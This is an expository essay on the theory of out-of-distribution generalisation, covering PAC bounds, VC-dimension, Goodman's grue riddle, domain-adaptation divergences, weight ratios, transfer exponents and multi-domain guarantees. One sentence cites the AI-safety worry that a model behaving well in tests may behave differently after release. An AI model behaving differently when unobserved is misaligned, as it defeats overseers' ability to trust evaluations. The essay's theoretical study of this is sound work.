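# Out-of-distribution generalisation theory: can sparsity and maximum margin explain why deep models generalise beyond their training data?

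## What is out-of-distribution generalisation, and why does classical learning theory not cover it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs of a kind that its training data did not contain. For example, a classifier trained to recognise tumours on scans from one hospital generalises out of distribution if it also works at a second hospital with different machines and patients. People seldom use a model in exactly the conditions in which its training data was collected, and deep networks often perform well despite such changes. Classical learning theory explains why a model should do well on new inputs of the same kind as its training data, but it offers no comparable explanation for inputs of another kind.

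*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour (0 for dark green, 1 for dark brown) and its softness (0 for rock hard, 1 for mushy). Every mango is a point in a square. The *ground truth* f is the rule that gives the correct label, good or bad, for each point. A *hypothesis* is any candidate for that rule, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of candidates the learner may choose from, such as all the ways of dividing the square with a straight line. The *training distribution* D describes how often each combination of colour and softness occurs among the mangoes she has already tasted, and the *test distribution* D′ describes the same for the mangoes she will meet later.

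If she stays with the same stall in the same season, D′ equals D. If the winter shipments are greener and harder than anything she has tasted, D′ is concentrated on a corner of the square where she has no data. Unless stated otherwise, we study this form of the problem, where the distribution of inputs changes but the ground truth f stays the same.

### What the classical theory guarantees

The standard framework is *PAC (probably approximately correct) learning*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives m examples drawn independently from D, each with its correct label, and returns a hypothesis h. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of examples, h mislabels at most a fraction ε of new inputs from D. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, h must be at least 95 per cent accurate with probability at least 99 per cent. The guarantee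 must hold for every D and every ground truth in the class, so the learner doesn't need to know either in advance.

How large m must be depends on how flexible the class is. The *VC-dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, it contains a hypothesis that produces that labelling. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

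Straight lines in the mango square can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle. There are eight ways to label the points good or bad. In two of these, all three labels agree, and a line that passes to one side of the triangle produces them. In the other six, one corner differs from the other two, and a line can cut that corner off. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from them. If three of the points lie in a row, no line can separate the middle one from the outer two. The VC-dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and for linear rules on n features it is n + 1.

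The VC-dimension of a family of functions can differ from its number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Vapnik's example of sine curves whose only adjustable parameter is their frequency. This family has an infinite VC-dimension because, for any number of well-chosen points, a sine curve with a high enough frequency can pass on the required side of each one.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), proved that a class is learnable in this sense, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC-dimension is finite. The quantitative version, in the form that Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give it, is that

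m ≥ C · (VCdim/ε) · log(1/(δε))

examples are enough, for some constant C. With that many, it is probable that *every* hypothesis in the class that fits the whole sample is accurate on D.

With C = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula gives 60 × 7.6, or about 456 mangoes, for lines in the plane with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Halving the permitted error to 0.025 raises this to 995. Making the permitted chance of failure a hundred times smaller raises it only to 732, so the number of examples depends much more on the permitted error than on the permitted chance of failure. A linear rule on 1,000 features has VC-dimension 1,001 and needs about 152,000 examples.

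The proof is worth following in outline, because it shows exactly where the assumption about the distribution enters. Consider one bad hypothesis, wrong on more than 5 per cent of inputs from D. Each training example has a better than 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that it survives 456 independent examples is below 0.95 to the power 456, or about 7 in 100 billion. The learner is in trouble only if some bad hypothesis survives, so the next step is to multiply by the number of bad hypotheses. There are infinitely many lines, but they can split 456 points in only so many ways. A result known as Sauer's lemma puts the number at about 16 million for a class of VC-dimension 3, against the roughly 10 to the power 137 labellings that are conceivable. The product is about one in a thousand. (A rigorous proof must compare the sample with a second, imaginary one before it may multiply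 like this, and the constant C pays for that.)

The argument depends on training examples exposing bad hypotheses. A bad hypothesis is one that errs on inputs from D, and the training examples also come from D, so a large enough sample will almost certainly reveal its errors. But if "bad" means wrong on D′, a hypothesis can be wrong on every test input without any training example exposing it.

A sharper version of the theorem would not help either, because theorists already know almost exactly how much data learning takes in the worst case when training and test data come from one distribution. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed that any learner needs on the order of (VCdim + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case. According to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), learners that merely fit the data need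 an additional factor of ln(1/ε) on the VC-dimension for some classes and distributions. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), Steve Hanneke gave a learner that avoids this factor and matches the lower bound up to a constant.

### Where it falls short of deep learning

The better known of the two shortfalls that Aaronson and colleagues point to concerns the size of the hypothesis class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The network fitted the training pictures perfectly and classified up to 89 per cent of the test pictures correctly. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones, the same network again reached 100 per cent on the training set, but only 9.78 per cent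 on the test set, which is chance level. A class that can fit 50,000 random labels behaves as if its VC-dimension were at least of that order. With d = 50,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula above requires some 3.5 million pictures, so it cannot account for the 89 per cent. Researchers disagree about whether this is still a mystery. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it is already explained by older bounds that depend on the complexity of the individual hypothesis and not on the size of the class. One such bound limits the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only where the hypotheses that fit the data are also compressible, which is a substantive assumption about the data that itself needs explaining. That seems right,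 though a bound of 16.6 per cent is still far more informative than anything the VC-dimension yields here.

Both sides of that dispute assume that test inputs come from the training distribution D, and this assumption is the second shortfall. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but set it aside because their puzzle does not depend on it. *VC Theory Overview*, an introductory post, explains that under this assumption an input that is improbable in training must also be improbable in testing. A learner can therefore do very badly on rare inputs while adding almost nothing to its expected error. When the test distribution D′ differs from D, those inputs may be the only ones it is tested on.

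### The pixel in the corner

Aaronson and colleagues show that a change in one pixel can be enough for classical learning theory's guarantee to lapse. In their example, a network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. The guarantee then doesn't cover a photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The ground-truth rule outputs x. The rule "x XOR y" outputs 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1, so it matches x when the pixel is red but labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat when the pixel is yellow. Two other rules also fit the training photographs, one that answers "cat" whenever the pixel is yellow and one that answers "dog" whenever it is yellow. If D′ consists of yellow-pixel photographs, half of them of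 dogs, the four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Red, cat | Red, dog | Yellow, cat | Yellow, dog | Error on D | Error on D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | cat | dog | cat | dog | 0% | 0% |
| x XOR y | cat | dog | dog | cat | 0% | 100% |
| "cat" whenever yellow | cat | dog | cat | cat | 0% | 50% |
| "dog" whenever yellow | cat | dog | dog | dog | 0% | 50% |

If the hypothesis class contains only these four rules, its VC-dimension is 2, because the rules produce all four labellings of the two yellow cases. With ε = δ = 0.01 and C = 1, the classical bound guarantees from about 1,840 photographs that every rule that fits them is at least 99 per cent accurate on D. The guarantee is true, since all four rules are 100 per cent accurate on D, but it is useless on D′, where their accuracy ranges from zero to 100 per cent. A million more photographs with red pixels would rule out none of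 the rules. The first shortfall is not the cause, since the class is tiny and the sample can be as large as we like.

The problem is worse with real images, because many features may never vary in training. With three such two-valued features instead of one, there are seven combinations that the learner has never seen. Each has a cat and a dog to label, which makes 14 unseen inputs and therefore 2^14, or 16,384, rules that agree on all the training data.

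Aaronson and colleagues chose the example of one yellow pixel because nobody expects it to make a practical network fail. A good theory of OOD generalisation would have to explain why networks succeed in such easy cases, as well as predict when they fail. The classical theorems give no reason to expect either outcome, and Aaronson and colleagues note that the XOR rule is nearly as easy to represent in a neural network as the correct one.

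### Goodman's riddle

The natural objection is that the XOR rule is contrived, since there is no obvious reason for the colour of one corner pixel to reverse the meaning of the rest of the picture. A sensible learner follows Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and chooses x.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman addressed this reply in another setting as early as 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, an object is *grue* if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, and *bleen* if it is blue until that date and green thereafter. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which supports both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses make different predictions from 2030 onwards. The date plays the same role as the pixel, because it has one value throughout the evidence and another when the prediction is tested.

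Goodman argued that "grue" seems more complicated than "green", with an arbitrary date built into it, only because of the language we start from. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, "green" is the complicated notion, since they can express it only as "grue until 1 January 2030, and bleen thereafter". The pixel example has the same symmetry. If z is x XOR y, then x is z XOR y, because applying XOR with y a second time undoes the first. For a learner whose basic variables are z and y, the disastrous rule z is therefore simple, while the correct rule x is a compound.

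Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the usual technical notions of simplicity do not escape this problem. The description length of a hypothesis depends on the code used to write it, and any hypothesis that is short in one code is long in another. Capacity measures such as the VC-dimension avoid this dependence only because they are properties of a whole class of hypotheses, so they give no basis for choosing between two members of the class that both fit the data.

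Changing the number that stands for "red" can change how a model generalises, even if the photographs and the training algorithm stay the same. Suppose a linear model with the score a·x + b·y + c is trained to output −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. All the weights start at zero, and gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error) runs until the fit is perfect. If a red pixel is coded as y = 0, the weight b never moves, because each of its updates is a multiple of y, so the pixel has no effect on the trained model even if its colour later changes. If the same red pixel is coded as y = 1, b and c receive identical updates, and training ends with a = 2 and b = c = −½. This model fits the training data equally well, but its output now depends on the pixel, and it classifies every dog as a cat if y exceeds 3.

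Goodman's argument shows that the preference for green over grue comes from something other than the evidence. It does not show that all languages predict equally well, or that anyone has to be neutral between the two. Aaronson and colleagues draw the corresponding conclusion for machine learning, that even when the training distribution, test distribution, sample and hypothesis class are all fixed, OOD generalisation may succeed or fail depending on which hypotheses the learner favours by default. This default hardly matters in the classical theory, where the guarantee covers any learner that fits the data, but it decides the outcome outside D.

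Every practical learner has such a default, because when many rules fit perfectly, the training algorithm still has to return one of them. Researchers call this preference the algorithm's *implicit bias*. It is well understood in linear models. Zhang and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time, settles on a solution with small weights, as in the calculation above. The preference is much less clear in deep networks. A full explanation must also state how D and D′ have to be related for the preference to lead to correct answers.

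On 29 October 2025, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, asked whether anyone can prove theorems that explain the present successes of OOD generalisation, as PAC learning and the VC-dimension explained success within one distribution in the 1980s. He was speaking to an alignment workshop of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and later published the talk as *Theory and AI Alignment*. His interest came from the worry in AI safety that a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently after release. He suggested two principles that might explain these successes. *Sparsity* is the idea that good rules depend on few of the available features: "green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the date. *Maximum margin* is the idea that training favours rules whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest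 training example. His 2026 paper with Lee and Li proves theorems for sparsity and lists the role of the margin among its open problems.

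## Can a guarantee rest on how similar the two distributions are?

An obvious way to extend the classical theory is to measure the distance between the training distribution D and the test distribution D′, and add it to the error. *Domain adaptation* theory takes this approach for learners that have plenty of labelled examples from D but few or no labels from D′. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then has to work for a new user, who receives different email but mostly agrees with the others about what counts as spam.

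The simplest distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event whatever. It has two drawbacks. Nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that have no effect on any hypothesis the learner might choose. Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only events of the form "h and h′ give different labels", where h and h′ are two hypotheses in the class. Their divergence d(D, D′) satisfies

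½ d(D, D′) = the largest value of |Pr_D[h ≠ h′] − Pr_D′[h ≠ h′]| over all pairs h, h′ in the class,

which always lies between 0 and 1. They also need a quantity λ, the smallest value of err_D(h) + err_D′(h) that any one hypothesis achieves, where err_D(h) is the fraction of inputs from D that h mislabels. If λ is large, no single rule in the class suits both distributions. The bound, which holds for every h in the class, is

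err_D′(h) ≤ err_D(h) + ½ d(D, D′) + λ.

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice, as a numerical example shows. Suppose h*, the rule that achieves λ, errs on 1 per cent of D and 2 per cent of D′, so λ is 3 per cent. The learner's rule h errs on 3 per cent of D. Wherever h and h* disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3 + 1 = 4 per cent of D. If half the divergence is 10 per cent, they disagree on at most 4 + 10 = 14 per cent of D′. Since h* errs on 2 per cent of D′, h errs on at most 14 + 2 = 16 per cent of it.

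One can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell inputs from D apart from inputs from D′. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. The estimate needs a lot of data, though. For lines in the plane and δ = 0.01, the allowance for sampling error in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is still about 0.32 with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, and falls to 0.04 with a million.

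λ cannot be estimated without labels from D′. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary learning in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. In ordinary learning, the learner can tell when a class contains no good rule for D, because every rule fits the training data badly. But a class can contain a perfect rule for D and still have no rule that works on both D and D′, which the learner cannot detect from the training data. They thought such cases were rare in practice, because the correct labelling is usually about equally simple in both domains.

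### A maximal divergence in an easy case

In the pixel example, the class contains both x and x XOR y, which disagree with probability 0 under D (red pixels) and 1 under D′ (yellow pixels). Half the divergence is therefore 1, the largest possible value. λ is 0 because the rule x is right everywhere. The bound on the test error of x is then 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, or 100 per cent, which holds for any rule.

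A cleverer proof could not repair this, because the bound covers every rule in the class, and the test error for x XOR y really is 100 per cent. If the class contained only x and its opposite, the divergence would be zero, because these two disagree on all photographs of either kind. The divergence depends on the class as much as on the photographs, and deep networks can represent a great many rules that use the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that requiring a small divergence is too strong a condition, and that it almost never holds in the cases that matter in practice.

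An experiment in the 2006 paper had already suggested this. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* to label words by part of speech, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They estimated the divergence between the two kinds of text by training a linear classifier to tell them apart.

| Representation of the text | Estimated divergence (maximum 2) | Training loss | Test error |
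|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations chosen to behave alike in both domains | 0.211 | 0.070 | 21.6% |

With the original features, the classifier could tell newspaper from journal with about 5 per cent error. Half the divergence is then about 0.9, so the upper bound on test error would be at least 90 per cent, while the actual error was 25.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the bound is for two labels and the program chose among many. The third row supports the theory, since the features with the lowest divergence and a low training loss also gave the lowest test error. But low divergence alone did not ensure a low test error, as the random combinations had low divergence and the highest test error.

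A natural strategy is therefore to make the two domains look alike while keeping the training error low, and many later methods for deep networks try to do this. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which both aims are achieved but the classifier still fails on D′. The bound implies that λ is large in such a case. Conversely, *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) points out that many large models do well on test distributions clearly different from their training data, which worst-case bounds like this one do not explain.

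### The weight ratio

Another approach replaces the difference between probabilities with their ratio. Aaronson and colleagues take the *weight ratio* from work by Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner in 2012. It is

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of Pr_D[E] / Pr_D′[E] over all events E with Pr_D′[E] ≥ ε.

If ρ(ε) is 0.01, anything that happens in at least a fraction ε of test cases happens at least a hundredth as often in training. Their Theorem 2 states that, when the ground truth f belongs to the class and ρ(ε) is positive,

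m ≥ C · (VCdim/(ερ(ε))) · log(1/(δερ(ε)))

training examples are enough to make it probable that every hypothesis that fits them errs on at most a fraction ε of D′. This is the classical formula with ερ(ε) in place of ε.

To prove this, suppose that h is wrong on at least a fraction ε of D′. The event "h is wrong" is one of the events in the definition of ρ(ε), so h is wrong on at least a fraction ερ(ε) of D. By the classical theorem, with ερ(ε) as the permitted error, a sample of the stated size from D will probably contain, for every such h, an example that h gets wrong.

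Suppose that winter mangoes make up 1 per cent of those the shopper has tasted and all of those she will meet, and that they never look like summer ones. The weight ratio ρ is then 0.01. For lines in the plane with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and C = 1, she needs about 73,000 mangoes instead of 456. Of this 160-fold increase, a factor of 100 comes from dividing by ρ and the remaining factor of 1.6 from the logarithm. Most of the increase is due to the rarity of winter mangoes, since a sample of 73,000 contains about 730 of them.

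The learner needs much more data when no rule in the class is perfect. For this case, Aaronson and colleagues prove that the test error is at most (opt + λ)/ρ + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. The required sample grows with 1/(ρε)², so with ρ = 0.01 the learner needs ten thousand times as much data as with ρ = 1. Even then, if opt is 1 per cent and λ is 2 per cent, the bound is above 300 per cent, which is useless.

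Restricting the definition to events of probability at least ε allows for a few test inputs of an entirely new kind. Suppose that 1 per cent of test inputs come from a region that training never reached and the rest follow D. Then ρ(0.05) is about 0.81, because an event that covers 5 per cent of D′ must include some familiar inputs. Guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy therefore takes only slightly more data than before. But ρ(0.01) is zero, because the new region has probability 0.01 under D′ and never occurs in training, so no sample is large enough to guarantee 99 per cent accuracy.

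When most test inputs lie outside the support of D, the theorem gives no guarantee. A yellow pixel has probability 1 under D′ and 0 under D, so ρ(ε) is zero for every ε. Shrinking the hypothesis class helped with the divergence, but it doesn't help here because the weight ratio covers all events, not just the errors that some hypothesis could make. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes most of the interesting cases, and then apply the ratio to the relevant features alone.

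### What no learner can do without

These bounds concern learners that only fit the training data. An algorithm might also use the unlabelled test inputs to adjust its rule. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined whether this could make some of the assumptions unnecessary. A small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient. They proved that *covariate shift*, the assumption that the correct labelling is the same under D and D′, cannot replace either of them, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

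Their construction for a small divergence without a small λ uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line and the class of threshold rules, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. D is uniform over the odd-numbered points and D′ over the even-numbered ones. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so half the divergence is only 1/1000. All the training labels are 0, while the even points may be all 0 or all 1. Both cases satisfy covariate shift, because D and D′ have no points in common and a single ground truth can cover them both. The learner receives the same data in either case. Whatever rule it returns, its test errors in the two cases add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. If the even points are labelled 1, λ is 0.999, but the learner cannot detect this from its data.

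The following example has a small λ but not a small divergence. D is uniform between 0 and 1, and the training labels are 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 everywhere else. D′ covers only the range from 0.99 to 1. If the test inputs have the label 1, the rule that always answers 1 errs on 2 per cent of D and on none of D′. If they have the label 0, the rule that answers 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it errs on 1 per cent of D and on none of D′. λ is therefore tiny in both cases, but a different rule achieves it in each. Interleaving odd and even points within the last hundredth, as before, makes both cases consistent with covariate shift, and the learner again cannot tell them apart.

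The pixel example has the same structure. λ is zero and covariate shift holds whether the true rule is x or x XOR y. A million unlabelled photographs with yellow pixels would not help decide between the two rules. Ben-David and colleagues arrive at Goodman's riddle through learning theory.

Their second construction also counts against the popular remedy of giving extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the test inputs. Without the interleaving, ordinary training would choose the cut-off at 0.97, because it gives 1 per cent training error and the alternative gives 2. If the test labels are 1, this rule is wrong on every test input, and reweighting towards the last hundredth corrects almost all of the errors. If the test labels are 0, the ordinary rule is right on every test input, and reweighting makes it wrong on almost all of them. The covariate shift assumption fails in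 this last case, but a learner without test labels cannot know that.

Ben-David and colleagues argue that the problem does not require distributions with no point in common, because giving each missing point a very small probability changes nothing essential. The weight ratio is then positive, but for any given sample size it can be made so small that the missing points almost certainly never appear. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the difficulty remains even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions relate, and even if a small class contains a perfect rule for the test task. The number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, so the number of labels needed depends on the VC-dimension in the usual way.

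The impossibility theorems rule out guarantees that cover every pair of distributions satisfying the stated assumptions. They don't show that learning fails in ordinary cases, or that guarantees based on other kinds of assumptions are impossible.

### Transfer exponents

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) argue in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* that a divergence can be badly pessimistic even when it is well below its maximum. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 2 in training and between 0 and 1 in testing, and that the correct rule is a threshold at ½. Moving the threshold slightly away from ½ adds exactly twice as much error in testing as in training. A learner with 1 per cent error in training therefore has 2 per cent in testing, and both errors go to zero together. Yet even a divergence that compares hypotheses only with the correct rule is ¼, so a guarantee based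 on it would allow a quarter of test inputs to be wrong however much data the learner has.

Their *transfer exponent* describes this relation directly. If the labels contain no noise, γ is a transfer exponent from D to D′ when, for some constant C and every h in the class,

err_D′(h)^γ ≤ C · err_D(h).

With γ = 1, the test error shrinks in proportion to the training error. With γ = 2 and C = 1, a training error of 1 per cent permits a test error of 10 per cent, and bringing the test error down to 1 per cent requires a training error of 0.01 per cent. The exponent rises above 1 when training inputs become scarce near the true decision boundary. It can also fall below 1 if training inputs are concentrated near the boundary, in which case an example from D is more useful for learning than one from D′. Unlike a distance, the exponent depends on the direction of transfer, so learning on D′ and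 testing on D may be easier than the reverse.

It can also yield guarantees outside the support of D. Suppose that training inputs lie on a sphere around the origin, that test inputs lie on a larger one, and that the class contains only linear rules through the origin. No test input can occur in training, so the weight ratio is zero. But such a rule gives the same label to every point along a ray from the origin, so its error is the same on both spheres, and γ and C are both 1. This guarantee depends on the restriction on the class. In the pixel example, no finite γ exists, because x XOR y has a training error of 0 and a test error of 1.

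Hanneke and Kpotufe also studied learners that have some labelled test examples. In the worst case, the best achievable error is, up to constants, the smaller of the errors that the training sample and the labelled test sample would give separately. For threshold rules with γ = 2 and no noise, 10,000 training examples give about the same error as 100 labelled test examples. A learner can reach the best rate without knowing γ. The main results assume that one rule in the class is the best for both D and D′. Without that assumption, the bound has an extra term for the gap in error on D′ between the best rule for D and the best rule for D′.

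The idea comes from *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018), which used an exponent to measure how poorly D covers the regions where D′ has most of its probability. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) extends this work to predicting numerical values and replaces the exponent with a "transfer function". For some combinations of sample sizes, the better of the two samples again determines the rate, while for others the two samples together do better than either alone. The theory still assumes covariate shift and some regularity in the distributions and the function to be learned.

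### Bounds for the model that training produced

All the guarantees so far cover every hypothesis in the class, or every one that fits the data. For deep networks it seems more promising to use properties of the one model that training returned, or of a small neighbourhood around it. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Germain and colleagues applied to domain adaptation in 2016, concern the average error of hypotheses drawn from a probability distribution that the learner chooses after seeing the data. (Other bounds use a divergence that takes the margin into account.)

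*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) divides the space of labelled examples into K regions. It bounds the test loss by the training loss plus three terms: the difference between how often training and test examples fall into each region, twice the largest variation of the loss within a region, and an allowance for sampling. A shift that only moves inputs around within a region therefore adds nothing to the bound if the model's loss is the same throughout that region. If the regions don't depend on the corner pixel, the rule x has no variation within a region and gets a good bound, while x XOR y gets a useless one. This is a real improvement on the divergence. But computing the variation requires knowing the loss on yellow-pixel photographs, which is what the bound is meant to estimate.

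Zou and colleagues avoid this by bounding the variation in terms of *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly and needs only training data. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. It also assumes that, within each region, the loss is smooth and the training example with the largest loss lies close to a point where the loss is lowest. The bound becomes loose when there are many regions. With a loss between 0 and 1, 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 regions, the sampling term alone is about 0.5. Splitting the range of each of ten features in half produces 1,024 regions.

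The most practical bound of this family is due to Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They start from the trained network h and look for a *critic*, another classifier that agrees with h on D as often as possible and disagrees with it on D′ as often as possible. Write Δ(g) for the rate at which h and g disagree on D′ minus the rate at which they disagree on D. For the ground truth f, Δ(f) is exactly the amount by which the error of h rises from D to D′. Nobody can compute Δ(f) without test labels, but if the best critic g has Δ(g) ≥ Δ(f), then

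err_D′(h) ≤ err_D(h) + Δ(g).

If h errs on 5 per cent of D, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 per cent of D and 20 per cent of D′, the test error is at most 5 + (20 − 2) = 23 per cent, plus an allowance for sampling. This bound is tighter than the 2010 bound because h is fixed, so the search covers single critics instead of all pairs of rules. Rosenfeld and Garg report valid and informative bounds for deep networks across a wide range of benchmarks, and say that their condition on the critic holds in practice "effectively 100% of the time".

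The "almost" in the title refers to that condition. The class of critics must be rich enough to include one whose Δ is at least as large as that of the true labelling. But if the class includes x XOR y, then Δ(g) is 1 in the pixel example and the bound is as uninformative as before. A good result on a benchmark therefore depends on a class of critics that excludes the Goodman-like rules, and the theorem does not explain why the true labelling should not follow such a rule.

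Standard training cannot maximise a count of disagreements directly, so it optimises a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that existing substitutes are inconsistent: even with unlimited data, the critic that optimises them may not be the one that disagrees most. If training produces a weaker critic, the computed bound on test error may be lower than the true error.

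## Does training on several distributions guarantee success on new ones?

Training data often comes from several sources. A tumour classifier, for example, might learn from scans at twenty hospitals and then have to work at others. Each hospital is a *domain*, with its own distribution of patients and machines. Unlike a single training distribution D, several domains can be compared to find which patterns hold everywhere and which are peculiar to one place. A theorem much like the classical one applies to the other hospitals if the twenty are a random sample of all hospitals, but no such theorem is possible if the new hospital can be any hospital at all.

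### Randomly sampled domains

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that the training domains are drawn independently at random from a large family, and that later domains are drawn the same way. The goal is a hypothesis whose error is at most τ, say 30 per cent, on all but a small fraction γ of domains. They also assume that some hypothesis in the class has an error of at most τ − α on every domain, for some small α. They assume nothing else about how the domains resemble one another.

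The number of domains the learner needs depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which is like the VC-dimension but with domains in place of inputs. A class shatters a set of domains if, for every subset, it contains a hypothesis with error below τ − α on each domain in the subset and above τ on each of the others. The dimension is the size of the largest set of domains the class shatters.

Suppose, for example, that a blood test gives a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and that patients who score 1 or 2 are ill while the others are healthy. The class contains only four rules. Three of them call a patient ill if the score is at least 1, at least 2 or at least 3, and the fourth never calls a patient ill. At hospital A, 60 per cent of patients score 0 and 40 per cent score 2. At hospital B, 60 per cent score 0, 20 per cent score 1 and 20 per cent score 3.

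| Rule | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill from 1 upwards | 0% | 20% |
| Ill from 2 upwards | 0% | 40% |
| Ill from 3 upwards | 40% | 40% |
| Never ill | 40% | 20% |

With τ = 30 per cent and α = 5 per cent, an error counts as low below 25 per cent and as high above 30 per cent. The four rules produce all four combinations of low and high, so the class shatters the two hospitals and the dimension is 2. The class's VC-dimension is only 1, because no rule of this form can classify a low score as ill and a higher one as healthy.

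Dwork and colleagues prove that the domain shattering dimension of a class with VC-dimension d is at most of the order of d · log(1/α), and that some classes reach this value. If a class shatters k domains, it contains 2^k hypotheses, any two of which differ in error by more than α on at least one domain. A sample of the order of k/α² inputs from each domain is enough to preserve all these differences. The hypotheses therefore label about k²/α² points in 2^k different ways. By Sauer's lemma, this is possible only if k is at most of the order of d · log(1/α). Any class with a finite VC-dimension is therefore also learnable across randomly sampled domains. The domain shattering dimension can also be far below d, and is at most 1 if all the domains are alike, however complex the class.

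The learner in the theorem chooses the hypothesis whose worst error on any training domain is smallest. Pooling the data and minimising the average error can fail. For example, one hypothesis might have 30 per cent error on every domain, while another has no error on half the domains and 50 per cent on the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25 per cent, but misses the target on half the domains.

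Let g be the domain shattering dimension and n the number of training domains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of new domains on which the chosen hypothesis has an error above τ is at most of the order of

(g · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

With g = 2, δ = 0.01 and a constant of 1, this is about 10 per cent for 1,000 hospitals and 1.7 per cent for 10,000. For twenty hospitals it is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. The true requirement may be smaller, since the lower bound that Dwork and colleagues prove lacks the factor log² n. (Their lower bound also concerns a slightly stricter error threshold, and may require adding a few domains to the family.)

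The proof follows the classical argument but uses training domains instead of training examples to expose bad hypotheses. It therefore keeps the classical assumption and applies it to domains, requiring training and test domains to come from the same distribution over domains. With medical data, for example, the assumption would apply to hospitals instead of patients.

### Domains made by transforming the data

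Sometimes the learner has only one training distribution but knows how the test data will differ. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, describe each test distribution as a transformation of the training distribution, such as a rotation of every image, that leaves the labels unchanged. The learner applies every transformation in a given collection to its training examples and chooses the hypothesis whose highest error across the transformations is smallest.

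This solves the pixel example if the learner knows that recolouring the corner pixel never changes the animal. It can then recolour that pixel in its training photographs. The rule x XOR y gives the wrong answer on every recoloured photograph, so a single one is enough to eliminate it.

The number of examples needed is of the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε², where V is the VC-dimension of the class of rules that apply a transformation and then a hypothesis. For k transformations, V is at most of the order of the original VC-dimension plus log k. For most neural networks, linear transformations do not increase V, even if there are infinitely many of them. The first layer of such a network multiplies the input by a matrix W, so transforming the input by a matrix T beforehand has the same effect as replacing W with WT, which the class already allows. For other transformations, Montasser and colleagues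 construct classes of VC-dimension 1 for which V is arbitrarily large, and prove that any learner restricted to hypotheses in the class then needs at least of the order of V examples.

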